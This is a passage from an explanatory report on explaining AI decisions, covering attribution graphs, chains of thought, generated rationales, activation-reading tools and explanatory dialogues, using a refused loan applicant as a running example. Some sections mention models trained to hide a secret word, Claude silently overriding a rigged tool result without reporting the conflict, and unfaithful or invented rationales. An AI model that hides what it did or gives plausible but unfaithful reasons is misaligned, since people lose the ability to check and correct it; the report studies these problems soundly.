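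Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features in their place. The output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had used the Texas step.

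Such experiments are necessary because the graph describes the substitute rather than the model itself. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt in question only because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder misses. The method guarantees this match, so it does not show that anyone has understood the model. Running the substitute without the error nodes is more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small research model, their largest transcoder gave the same most likely next word as the model in 50 per cent of cases. They had picked prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text.

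Pruning a graph makes it easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measured this trade-off for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three-quarters of it and lowers completeness by 0.17 points, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Pruning it to 27 nodes lowers completeness by another 0.12. Other prompts are harder, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a larger loss with a related method, where only small circuits could be interpreted, and these scored 0.21 for faithfulness. That score measures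 how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces, so it is closer to what this report calls fidelity.

Some graphs leave out the most important step. When Claude was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, it correctly chose B. In the graph, this answer came mainly from a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that part of the computation ran through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed without explaining. A reader could conclude that Claude had picked a letter without using the dates. When the model refused a disguised request for malware, error nodes covered almost the whole prompt, and the researchers couldn't trace the reason for the refusal.

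Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published examples as successes. Long paths through a graph are also less reliable than short ones. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and original models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more over later layers.

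Like MYCIN's trace, a graph covers a single run. In a joint review of later replications, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and several other organisations, call the graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other methods have produced evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. The graphs showed what looked like entries in a lookup table instead of this structure. The sum and the answer were the same in both accounts, so someone who read only the graph would have had no reason to suspect that it had missed the general pattern.

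The replications confirmed some of the original findings. Gemma 2, a much smaller model from Google, also represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of system. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 corresponding parts of an image generator without any error nodes, and reports that the images for 512 prompts stayed qualitatively the same. This is a harder test of the substitute than matching the original model's output on one prompt with corrections, but different steps could still produce similar images.

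Technical progress on the graphs has been gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raises completeness from 0.894 to 0.902 and the replacement score, a stricter measure that rewards complete explanations, from 0.577 to 0.617. Higher scores mean the graph has fewer gaps, but someone still has to interpret it.

### A chain of thought as a display

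Almost anyone can read a chain of thought. Each piece of a language model's output depends on the text before it, so if the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. Some researchers therefore count a chain of thought as a display of the process. MYCIN's conclusion that an organism was facultative was an intermediate result that later rules could use, and a written step such as "debt and the missed payment together cost one point" can have the same role. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

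Others count a chain of thought as a rationale because it is made of ordinary sentences that appear to give reasons. Readers give those sentences their usual meaning, but the model may not have used them that way. The text also omits much of the computation. In the Dallas example, Claude internally identified Texas as an intermediate step but wrote only "Austin".

The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate two claims about the same text. A developer may claim only that the model wrote the text before it answered, which presents part of the process and can be confirmed with a log. If the developer also claims that the text gives the model's reasons for its answer, they are offering a rationale and need evidence that the text is faithful.

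A summary of a model's reasoning describes the process instead of showing it. Suppose that a language model applies the lender's formula in writing. It leaves out the last term and gets 0.4, then corrects the score to −0.6. A second program summarises this as "The applicant's debt and missed payment put his score below zero." The summary is true and far easier to read, but it is a rationale that the model did not use to reach the answer, and it can contain mistakes of its own. It also omits the slip, which the engineer would want to know about because the model might not correct the next one. Showing the summary with a link to the full text would serve both readers, if the developer is willing to release the full text.

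In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) cite OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as a case where people see a summary instead of the chain of thought. They tested whether the reasoning text that helps models most is also the text people find readable. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long chains of thought, answered questions about which events happened at the same time. Bhambri and colleagues then trained four smaller models on four versions of the reasoning behind its correct answers: R1's raw text, summaries of under 100 words, explanations written after the fact, and short traces that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

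The raw text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people liked it least. For each version, 25 participants read five examples and rated them on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Raw text | Summary | Later explanation | Assembled by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Reasoning was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
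| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

In this study, the most useful text for training was the hardest to read, while the algorithm's traces were the easiest to read and among the least useful. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, argues that requiring traces to be correct and readable can limit a model's accuracy. The experiments tested text as training material for other models, on one kind of question, so they do not show that R1 itself would answer worse if it had to write more clearly. The participants also saw only reasoning that had led to right answers, so their ratings do not show whether they would have caught a mistake.

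The second row of the table shows what Bhambri and colleagues call "faithfulness", but they asked whether the reasoning agreed with the facts in the question, which a reader can check, not whether it matched what R1 had done. A summary could therefore score higher than the text it summarises. They conclude that developers should write separate explanations for users instead of treating a chain of thought as one. This would probably help comprehension, but it would also remove the raw text's one advantage, that the model had it available when it answered.

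### What a display asks of the system and the reader

| Display | What the system has to supply | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | A record of goals, rules and answers | Knowledge of the subject, and time to follow several rules |
| Shapley attributions | Many outputs for altered inputs, and a baseline | An understanding of the baseline and of joint effects |
| Attribution graph | The weights and intermediate values, and a trained substitute | Knowledge of neural networks, and often hours for one prompt |
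| Chain of thought | The full text, unsummarised | Patience, and enough knowledge to spot a bad step |

Access to the model often determines which type of explanation is possible before anyone considers the reader. The auditor can calculate Shapley attributions without seeing the formula, as long as the lender lets her submit test cases, but she would need a language model's weights to produce an attribution graph for it. For a model such as Claude, whose weights are not public, she would depend on what the developer chose to show her. For models with public weights, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software and a website where anyone can generate graphs. Generating them still takes a lot of computation, even for small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs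 are hard to fit in memory.

Readers may not have time to work through these explanations. Physicians in a MYCIN group survey of 200 rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice. This shows that experts want explanations, but not that a doctor with a patient waiting would take the time to type WHY four times. Engineers looking for a fault have a better reason to spend an afternoon on a trace or a graph, and they can test their conclusions by changing the system.

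The applicant can do neither, so a lender that sends him attributions has to explain more. It could add that the figures are relative to a customer who has no debt and no missed payments, and that one of the four lost points arises only because he has both. Those two facts would restore the baseline and the joint effect. He would also need to know that the pass mark is zero to tell whether four points is a narrow miss or a hopeless case.

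## Giving a reason in ordinary language

A lender that doesn't want to send customers a baseline and a column of figures can send a sentence instead. Here are three that it could send to the refused applicant:

1. "We refused your application because you owe half your income and have missed a payment, and each makes the other count for more."
2. "We refused your application because you owe half your income and have missed a payment, and each took points off your final score."
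3. "We refused your application because you rent your home, and customers who rent have less to fall back on if money runs short."

All three are easy to read. Each is a single sentence of 23 words and 31 syllables, so a readability formula based on those counts would rate them equally. Each also gives a reason a sensible lender might have. But the loan formula has no input for housing, so the third reason is made up. If the applicant owned his home outright and nothing else changed, he would still score −0.6.

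The second sentence is true but leaves out the deciding factor. He lost an extra point for the combination of debt and the missed payment, and without that deduction he would have got the loan. Only the first sentence mentions this joint effect.

The third letter could do the most harm. If the missed payment is a bank's mistake, either of the first two letters would lead him to check it, while the third would make him worry about his rent instead. He couldn't tell from the wording that it was misleading. To judge a rationale, a reader has to know how the lender produced it and what, if anything, connects it to the model's calculation.

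### Filling in a template

In the simplest method, a person writes a sentence with gaps and a program fills them in from the calculation. MYCIN produced English versions of its rules this way. The lender could use the first letter whenever an applicant scores below zero but would score zero or more without the joint term. This applicant meets that condition, so the program fills in his debt and his missed payments.

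The letter closely reflects the model here because it uses the same numbers as the decision. But the template, which a person wrote, can still make the letter inaccurate. If the template listed the two largest separate deductions, he would get the second letter every time. If the lender later removed the joint term from its formula but forgot to update its templates, customers would keep receiving well-written sentences about an effect that no longer existed.

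Templates also need a small number of meaningful quantities to report. The loan formula supplies them, but a neural network doesn't, so a lender using one would first have to compute quantities such as Shapley attributions. The letter would then need to name the baseline, because "your short time in the job counted against you" is true only in comparison with someone who has stayed longer.

### Selecting the words that mattered

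If a model's input is text, a program can pick out the words that mattered most and show them as the reason. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys these "extractive" rationales alongside "abstractive" ones, which are written in new words. In one of its examples, the task is to recognise book reviews, and the phrase "in this book" may be reason enough. A phrase like this only just counts as a rationale, because the reader has to work out how it supports the classification.

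Some programs choose the words of an explanation after the model has answered. LIME, for example, can estimate each word's influence by removing words from the input and measuring how the output changes. This approximates the model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. As with Shapley attributions, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

In other systems, one network first selects part of the text, and a second network receives only that part and gives the answer. This is a stronger guarantee, since the second network can't have used words it never received. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, the selection shows which words the second network received, not how it used them. The first network also processes the whole text, and its selection may already have determined the answer for reasons that nobody can see.

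A highlighted word can also be hard to interpret. The survey gives the sentence "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", which a model should label as negative. Highlighting "great" would confuse a reader who didn't know which "great" it was and that "not" came before it. One study in the survey found that people prefer short phrases to single words, but few researchers have compared the options.

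### Learning from what people say

A third method is to collect reasons that people have given and train a model to produce similar ones. These tend to suit human readers because they resemble human explanations, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that they may not represent what the model does, for the same reason. Even people who give a text the same label often mark different parts of it as the reason.

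The best-known example is a series of studies by Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues on Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog through traffic and across a river on floating logs. They trained software agents to play it using Q-learning, a method in which the agent learns a value for each possible move in each situation and then makes the move with the highest value. An accurate technical explanation of any move would be that it had the highest value, which is of little use to most people.

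*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) reports the first study, in which 12 people on three continents were asked to think aloud while playing. The players matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that could generate a suitable sentence for any move, and trained a network on its sentences. On moves kept back for testing, the network's sentence matched the right rule in 69 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right in about 20 per cent at most. A sentence counted as right if it suited the situation in the game, and the test did not compare it with the agent's reasons.

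For the second study, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, dropped the grammar and used real speech. The procedure had five steps:

1. A player makes a move, and the game pauses for ten seconds while a microphone switches on and the player explains the move.
2. Software transcribes the explanation. The player can correct it at once, and again at the end while watching a replay.
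3. Sixty players, each taking about 36 minutes, produce more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations.
4. A program writes out the game board as a string of symbols, one for each object on the grid, and adds the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.
5. A network of a type common in machine translation learns to turn this string into the player's sentence. One half, the encoder, reads the symbols, and the other half, the decoder, writes the words one at a time.

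The network's input includes the situation and the move, so the sentence it produces is based partly on what happened. But the input doesn't include the values the agent used to choose the move. The stated reason comes from what people said when they made similar moves. If two agents made the same move in the same situation for different reasons, the network would receive the same input for both and could not distinguish them.

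The researchers built two versions of the generator. The "focused-view" version received only the seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog. The "complete-view" version received the whole board, with a fifth of the squares masked at random during training to keep it from relying on coincidences. When the frog moved right, the focused version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete version's explanation was that a more central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

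The second explanation sounds more thoughtful. But the researchers had found that their agent could learn to play well from a limited window, and a complete-view rationale for such an agent could cite a log or a truck that the agent couldn't see.

The researchers wrote that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent", and that the method gives up accuracy for speed. They recommended adding a more technical explanation where someone needs a deeper one. In defence of the method, they argued that people also give plausible reasons without full access to the causes of their behaviour, and that we accept these as some insight into each other's minds. The comparison is rather generous to the software, because a person's explanation at least comes from the brain that made the choice, whereas a Frogger rationale comes from a separate network trained to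 imitate how other players talk.

### What the Frogger audiences liked

*Automated Rationale Generation* reports two user studies. In the first, 128 people watched five short videos of the frog making a move. With each video they read three reasons: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and the remark that three researchers had agreed was best. They rated each reason on a five-point scale for whether it gave them confidence in the frog's ability, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand the move.

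The network's reasons received higher ratings than random ones on all four questions, but lower ratings than the reasons the researchers chose. The researchers acknowledge that random reasons are easy to outperform, since they may describe cars or logs that are not there. The complete-view reasons also received higher ratings than the focused ones.

The second study asked 65 other people to compare the two versions directly. Most preferred the complete view, although some found the shorter reasons easier to follow.

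| Question | Chose focused view | Chose complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

The participants' comments are more worrying than their choices. One participant wanted the longer reasons in order to find the faulty step in the robot's reasoning and fix it. Another thought that knowing the robot's plan would let people catch mistakes in advance. Both uses require a faithful explanation, but there was no guarantee that these reasons were faithful.

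The studies could not have shown whether the reasons were faithful to an agent's decisions, because human players made the moves in the videos. The ratings measure plausibility, and some participants judged a reason by whether they would have given it themselves. According to the 2017 paper, conventional learning algorithms don't learn to play Frogger as people do, so a reason that sounds like the reader's own may be a bad description of how the agent plays.

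### Who reads the reason

*Rationalization* also described an experiment to test whether people like a rationale simply because the alternatives are worse. In it, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves in a space-rescue version of the game. One robot gave reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers.

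Answers in the early studies suggested that people who knew computing might read the explanations differently, and *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed testing this. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 96 students on an AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The numbers were the agent's real values for its possible moves, but they had no labels, and participants did not learn what they meant. Everyone saw each of the three robots succeed and fail, then ranked them on five qualities. In the table, "level" means the study found no statistically clear difference.

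| Quality | Students of AI | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first, the others level | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons first, the others level | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
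| Friendliness | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then announcements | All level |

Reasons did best overall, but participants without an AI background clearly preferred them to bare announcements only for friendliness. Some of these participants liked announcements such as "I will move right" because they were short and confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. The announcements explained nothing, but they gave these participants a sense that the robot was working properly. A bank's statement that "We have assessed your application against our lending criteria" may reassure customers similarly.

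The numbers impressed both groups more than they should have. The students thought the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but ranked the robot that produced them as more intelligent. Many believed that they could use the numbers to find faults, although a move's value doesn't show why the agent came to prefer that move. A few worked out roughly what the numbers were. Some people in the other group thought the robot must be clever because they could not understand it.

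The comparison is limited because students and online workers differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and participants only ranked the explanations rather than using them for a task. The robot that gave reasons also made jokes, and participants said it felt like a friend, so its personality may account for part of its success. Still, the result fits the evidence that data scientists put too much trust in attribution charts. People with technical training still seem to trust some explanations too much, though not the same ones as people without it.

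The researchers suggest a hybrid in which the user reads a sentence and can expand it to see the numbers behind it. The lender would send a letter with the sum attached. The sum would need labels, because without them it would only make the letter seem more precise.

### Asking a language model why

Building the Frogger generator required 60 people to talk through one simple game. A modern language model, trained on vast amounts of human writing, can produce a reason for almost anything on request. Self-explanations are therefore the easiest rationales to obtain, but they are also the hardest to trace to their source.

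Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model that takes the whole application form as input. The model refuses an applicant, and a member of staff asks it why. It then generates a likely continuation of the text containing the form, the refusal and the question. The same network produces both the decision and the reason, so the two are more closely connected than in Frogger, where a separate generator produced the reasons. The model may even use the same internal features both times, but the procedure doesn't require it to. It could instead produce a common reason for refusing loans, even if that reason didn't affect the decision.

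The third letter would also become much harder to catch. With the formula, anyone can see that housing is not an input. The application form probably does ask whether he rents, so a reason that mentions renting might be true.

If the lender asked the model for its reason before its decision, the reason would be a chain of thought, which may or may not affect the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who reviewed work up to 2023, say it is unclear and still debated whether models explain their own answers faithfully. Researchers have since tested this, for example by changing the input and checking whether the explanation changes with the answer.

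It is safer to keep using the formula to make the decision and have the language model only put the finished sum into words. A person or a simple program can then check the sentence against the sum.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers have begun to train models to read another model's activations instead of asking that model for its reasons. Activations are the intermediate values inside the network, long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in English, and answers the question.

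The oracle learns from examples with known answers. Its training tasks include classifying what the activations represent, recovering the words before or after the point in the text where the activations were taken, and answering questions about the other model's standing instructions. The researchers want it to handle other kinds of questions too, and they tested it on models separately trained to hide a secret word.

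An activation oracle's answers are tied to the model's process through the activations, which is a better tie than an outside observer has. The tie weakens when a question goes beyond the training examples, since nobody knows whether what the oracle learned still applies. The reader gets no warning when this happens, because an oracle's answer is a plain sentence with no sign of how certain it is (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026).

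Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to avoid the need for known answers. Their method, which they developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the average squared difference between the two activations as small as possible:

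L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, and R(z) is the activation that the second model rebuilds from z. A description good enough to rebuild an activation should contain much of the information in it. A score of 0 means the method does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that Claude had been reading, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

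Such descriptions are attractive because they can suggest reasons that a model leaves out of its reply. In one of the researchers' examples, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

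The researchers also tested whether a description matched something Claude used. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is good evidence of a causal link, though a loose one.

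Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that the descriptions become more informative with training and help investigators form hypotheses, which they should then check by other means. Individual statements can be wrong. When Claude was reading about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than those about specific details, and so were statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

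The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. This supports the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the reconstruction score compares lists of numbers and does not measure whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this by showing that deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false in any one description. They could also check only statements about the text Claude had read, so nobody knows how often statements about its plans or beliefs are wrong.

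The method also gives one of the few direct measurements of what is lost when someone tidies up an explanation. As the reconstructions improved, the writing got worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, which suggests that the exact wording did not contain a hidden code. But making a description coherent, or condensing it to two or three sentences, lowered the score substantially, because the edits removed some of what the second model needed. The score doesn't measure faithfulness, so this doesn't prove that the tidier versions were less true, but it is a reason to keep the originals.

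### Making a sentence accountable

Producing rationales used to take a lot of work because people had to supply the language. The Frogger team had to build a recording system and pay players to talk. Studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues review found that even asking people to mark the relevant words while they label a text can double the time they need. Language models have removed most of that work. The hard part now is connecting the rationale to the internals of the model being explained, and this step is easy to skip because the rationale reads just as well without it.

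For the loan formula, the lender can build the link easily. A program could block any letter that gives a reason other than debt, missed payments or years in the job, which would stop the third letter. Stopping the second takes more work. The program would have to recalculate the score using only the deductions that the letter mentions. Those deductions leave the applicant with 0.4, which does not explain a refusal, so the program would block the letter. If the lender used a language model instead of the formula, it could change "rents" to "owns" on the form and see whether the decision changed. It could not recalculate the score from selected deductions, because the model would not produce its decision by adding up deductions.

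The great advantage of a rationale is that the applicant needs very little expertise to read it, and this is true of all three letters. But he also needs to avoid trusting a reason just because it is well written. That is hard to learn, and the evidence from the AI students suggests that a technical education may not teach it. He can protect himself a little by asking what else would have to be true if the reason were correct. If he was refused for renting, an otherwise identical homeowner should have got the loan. To check this, he needs a person or program at the lender to run the formula again for that homeowner.

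## Explaining through dialogue

A dialogue lets the applicant check this himself by asking what the lender would have decided if he owned his home. The author of a letter has to guess what the reader will ask, and cannot answer questions the reader has after reading it.

Misunderstandings are also easier to catch in a dialogue. Suppose the applicant reads "you owe half your income" and thinks it refers to his monthly repayments. If he read this in a letter, the lender would never find out. In a conversation, his next question might reveal the mistake, and the system could correct it. The system could also skip what an applicant evidently knows, so it could give an accountant and a school leaver different answers.

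### A record of the explanation

*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) criticized the expert systems of the time because they could not clarify an explanation, elaborate on it or answer a follow-up question in context. Moore and Swartout's system planned each explanation by choosing from a set of strategies. It recorded its goal, the plan it had used and any assumptions about the user or the situation. When the user replied, the system used this record to work out what the reply referred to and what to try next.

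In the loan case, such a system might aim to make the applicant understand why he was refused. It names the deciding factors and assumes that he knows how lenders measure debt. He replies, "I don't follow." He doesn't say which part he found difficult, but the system has a record of an unmet goal, a strategy that has failed once and an assumption that may be wrong. It can therefore explain how lenders measure debt, or switch strategy and describe a similar applicant who got the loan. Without the record, it could only repeat itself or start again.

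### The moves in a conversation

A designer also needs to know what people usually do next in a conversation. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, worked this out from 398 explanation dialogues in journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court hearings. They labelled the parts of each dialogue by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument. They then used the patterns to derive a protocol, a set of rules about which move can follow which.

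| Latest move | What can come next |
|---|---|
| The person asks a question | The explainer asks for clarification or gives an explanation |
| The explainer gives an explanation | The person acknowledges it, asks a follow-up question or disputes it, or the dialogue ends |
| The person asks a follow-up question | The explainer explains further |
| The person disputes a claim | Either side accepts the other's argument or counters it, or the explainer explains further |

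A dispute forms a smaller dialogue inside the explanation, and the explanation can resume when the dispute is over. If the applicant says, "But I never missed a payment," the system should deal with that claim before it explains the effect of a missed payment. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a computer game about building railways. A software agent predicted the opponent's routes from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and the player could question it in a chat window. A hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages, following the protocol. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke its rules because dialogue moves overlapped, as when a player asked a question and started an argument before getting an answer.

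The result is weaker than 96 out of 101 suggests because the researcher was following the protocol, so half of each conversation was bound to fit it. It does show that the players rarely broke the protocol's rules. The study did not measure whether anyone understood the explanations.

A system that copies human conversation may also fail to check whether its explanations worked. In the transcripts, most types of dialogue ended with an explanation more often than with anything else, so the explainer often got no final sign that it had worked. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton included a stage for examining whether the person had understood, but Madumal and colleagues did not find a separate stage like this in their data and left it out. A lender might want to restore that stage, since the applicant may act on what he has understood.

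Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues, in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021), give the person receiving the explanation a larger role, arguing that the two sides construct it together. The explainer monitors how well the person is following and adjusts the help. The person provides the cues that make this possible, so on this view the applicant's "I don't follow" is part of the explanation.

Explaining through dialogue makes the auditor's job harder, because two applicants with identical refusals could get different explanations if they asked different questions. She can't approve one standard text, so she would have to read a sample of whole conversations.

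### From a question to an answer

The best-known working example of an explanatory dialogue is TalkToModel, which answers questions about models that make predictions from tables of data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A language model translates the user's question into a command in a small programming language. It learns to do this from 20,000 to 40,000 automatically generated pairs of questions and commands.
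2. The command specifies one or more of about two dozen operations, such as making a prediction, ranking the inputs by importance or finding changes that would reverse a decision. If a question about importance doesn't name a method, the system calculates several sets of attributions. It then prefers the set whose top-ranked inputs change the prediction most when it alters them slightly.
3. The system runs the operation on the model that it is explaining.
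4. It puts the result into a sentence template written for that operation.
5. It keeps the command, so that later questions can refer back to it.

In a sample conversation about predicting diabetes, the user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. The system runs the model twice and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent. Later the user asks which two inputs matter more than body mass index "for these people". To identify them, the system looks up the last filter in its record, age over 30, and then ranks the inputs for that group.

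The first step is the least reliable. The system blocks any command that breaks the rules of its language or names an input the model doesn't have, so it could not produce a command about the applicant's rent. But it could still produce a valid command that answers a different question from the one asked. On three sets of test questions, the best version produced exactly the right command 63.5 to 76.8 per cent of the time. For combinations of operations that it had not seen in training, the figure was only 24 to 51 per cent.

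Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard, where users click through screens to get the same kinds of information. The participants were 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model, and could choose "could not determine" as an answer.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
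|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| People trained in machine learning: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| People trained in machine learning: correct among those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79 per cent of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard, counting the questions they gave up on as wrong. Across the study, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

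This is strong evidence that the conversation helped people find facts about the model. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one patient. To answer them, the workers had to find the right tab and then the right patient. But everyone answered with the tool open, so the study did not test whether they could predict the model's behaviour afterwards or make better decisions with it.

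### The applicant's conversation

The applicant's short exchange with the lender could grow into a longer conversation. The table shows what the system does at each step.

| Question | What the system does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | Reads the saved sum | He has missed a payment while owing half his income. |
| Would I have got the loan without the missed payment? | Runs the formula with m = 0 | Yes, with a score of 1.4. |
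| I can't undo that. What else would help? | Puts m back to 1 and looks for the highest debt that still passes | Debts of 40 per cent of his income or less. |
| What if I wait a year? | Keeps m = 1, sets y = 3 and looks again | Debts of about 43 per cent or less, if he keeps his job. |
| So does everyone who owes more than 40 per cent get refused? | Runs the formula for someone with two years in the job and no missed payments | No. That person could owe up to 85 per cent. |
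| What counts as a missed payment? | Looks up the lender's definition | The definition, in plain words. |
| Why do debt and a missed payment cost more together? | Passes the question to a member of staff | The lender's reasons and its evidence about borrowers. |

The 40 per cent comes from holding the missed payment and his two years in the job constant, which reduces the formula to 2.4 − 6d. That is zero or more when d is at most 0.4.

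The first answer needs no new run if the lender kept the sum. If it didn't, the system has to rerun the version of the formula that made the decision, since a later version might produce a different reason or even an approval. The middle four answers require running the formula again, because the saved sum covers only the applicant's details at the time he applied. The system cannot answer the last two questions by running the formula.

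The third question shows why the record of the conversation matters. In its previous answer, the system assumed that he had no missed payments. If it kept that assumption, it would tell him he could owe up to 85 per cent of his income. The arithmetic would be correct, but he would apply again with his debts unchanged and be refused again.

The fifth question shows that he thinks a limit for someone with his record applies to everyone. A system that only gave him the number he needed would not correct this misunderstanding.

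### Answers without a calculation

Suppose the lender gives him a general-purpose chatbot with no access to the formula. He asks what would help, and it replies that a year of punctual payments should restore his chances. That is sensible advice about credit in general but wrong for this lender. The formula has no input for punctual payments and would still count the one he missed. After a year, only the extra time in his job would raise his score, by 0.2 points to −0.4.

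A capable language model could probably do the sums if its instructions included the formula. But if the lender used a neural network with millions of weights, there would be no short formula, and the chatbot would have to query the network or guess. This is why Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, let a language model choose the explanation method but leave the calculation to ordinary software. They argue that this reduces the risk of invented explanations, though they did not test it against a chatbot that answers by itself.

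The system in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) separates the two jobs more strictly. The language model specifies which functions to run and tells the user what it is about to do. The software then runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates. The language model never receives the results, so it can't misreport them, and the patient's records stay off the model provider's servers. One drawback is that the model may not be able to interpret a follow-up such as "why is that figure so high?", because it doesn't have the figure.

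This design guarantees that the calculation is done correctly, but the language model can still select the wrong calculation. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models, several of them lightweight versions, on 343 conversational turns. The models responded with the right functions and details, or correctly ran nothing, in 72 to 90 per cent of cases. When a user didn't name a patient, some models silently picked patient 0 or patient 1. The user would then see a correct explanation of the prediction for the wrong patient. This system shows the chosen function and patient beside the answer, which gives the user a chance to notice the error.

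### What practitioners want and what experiments find

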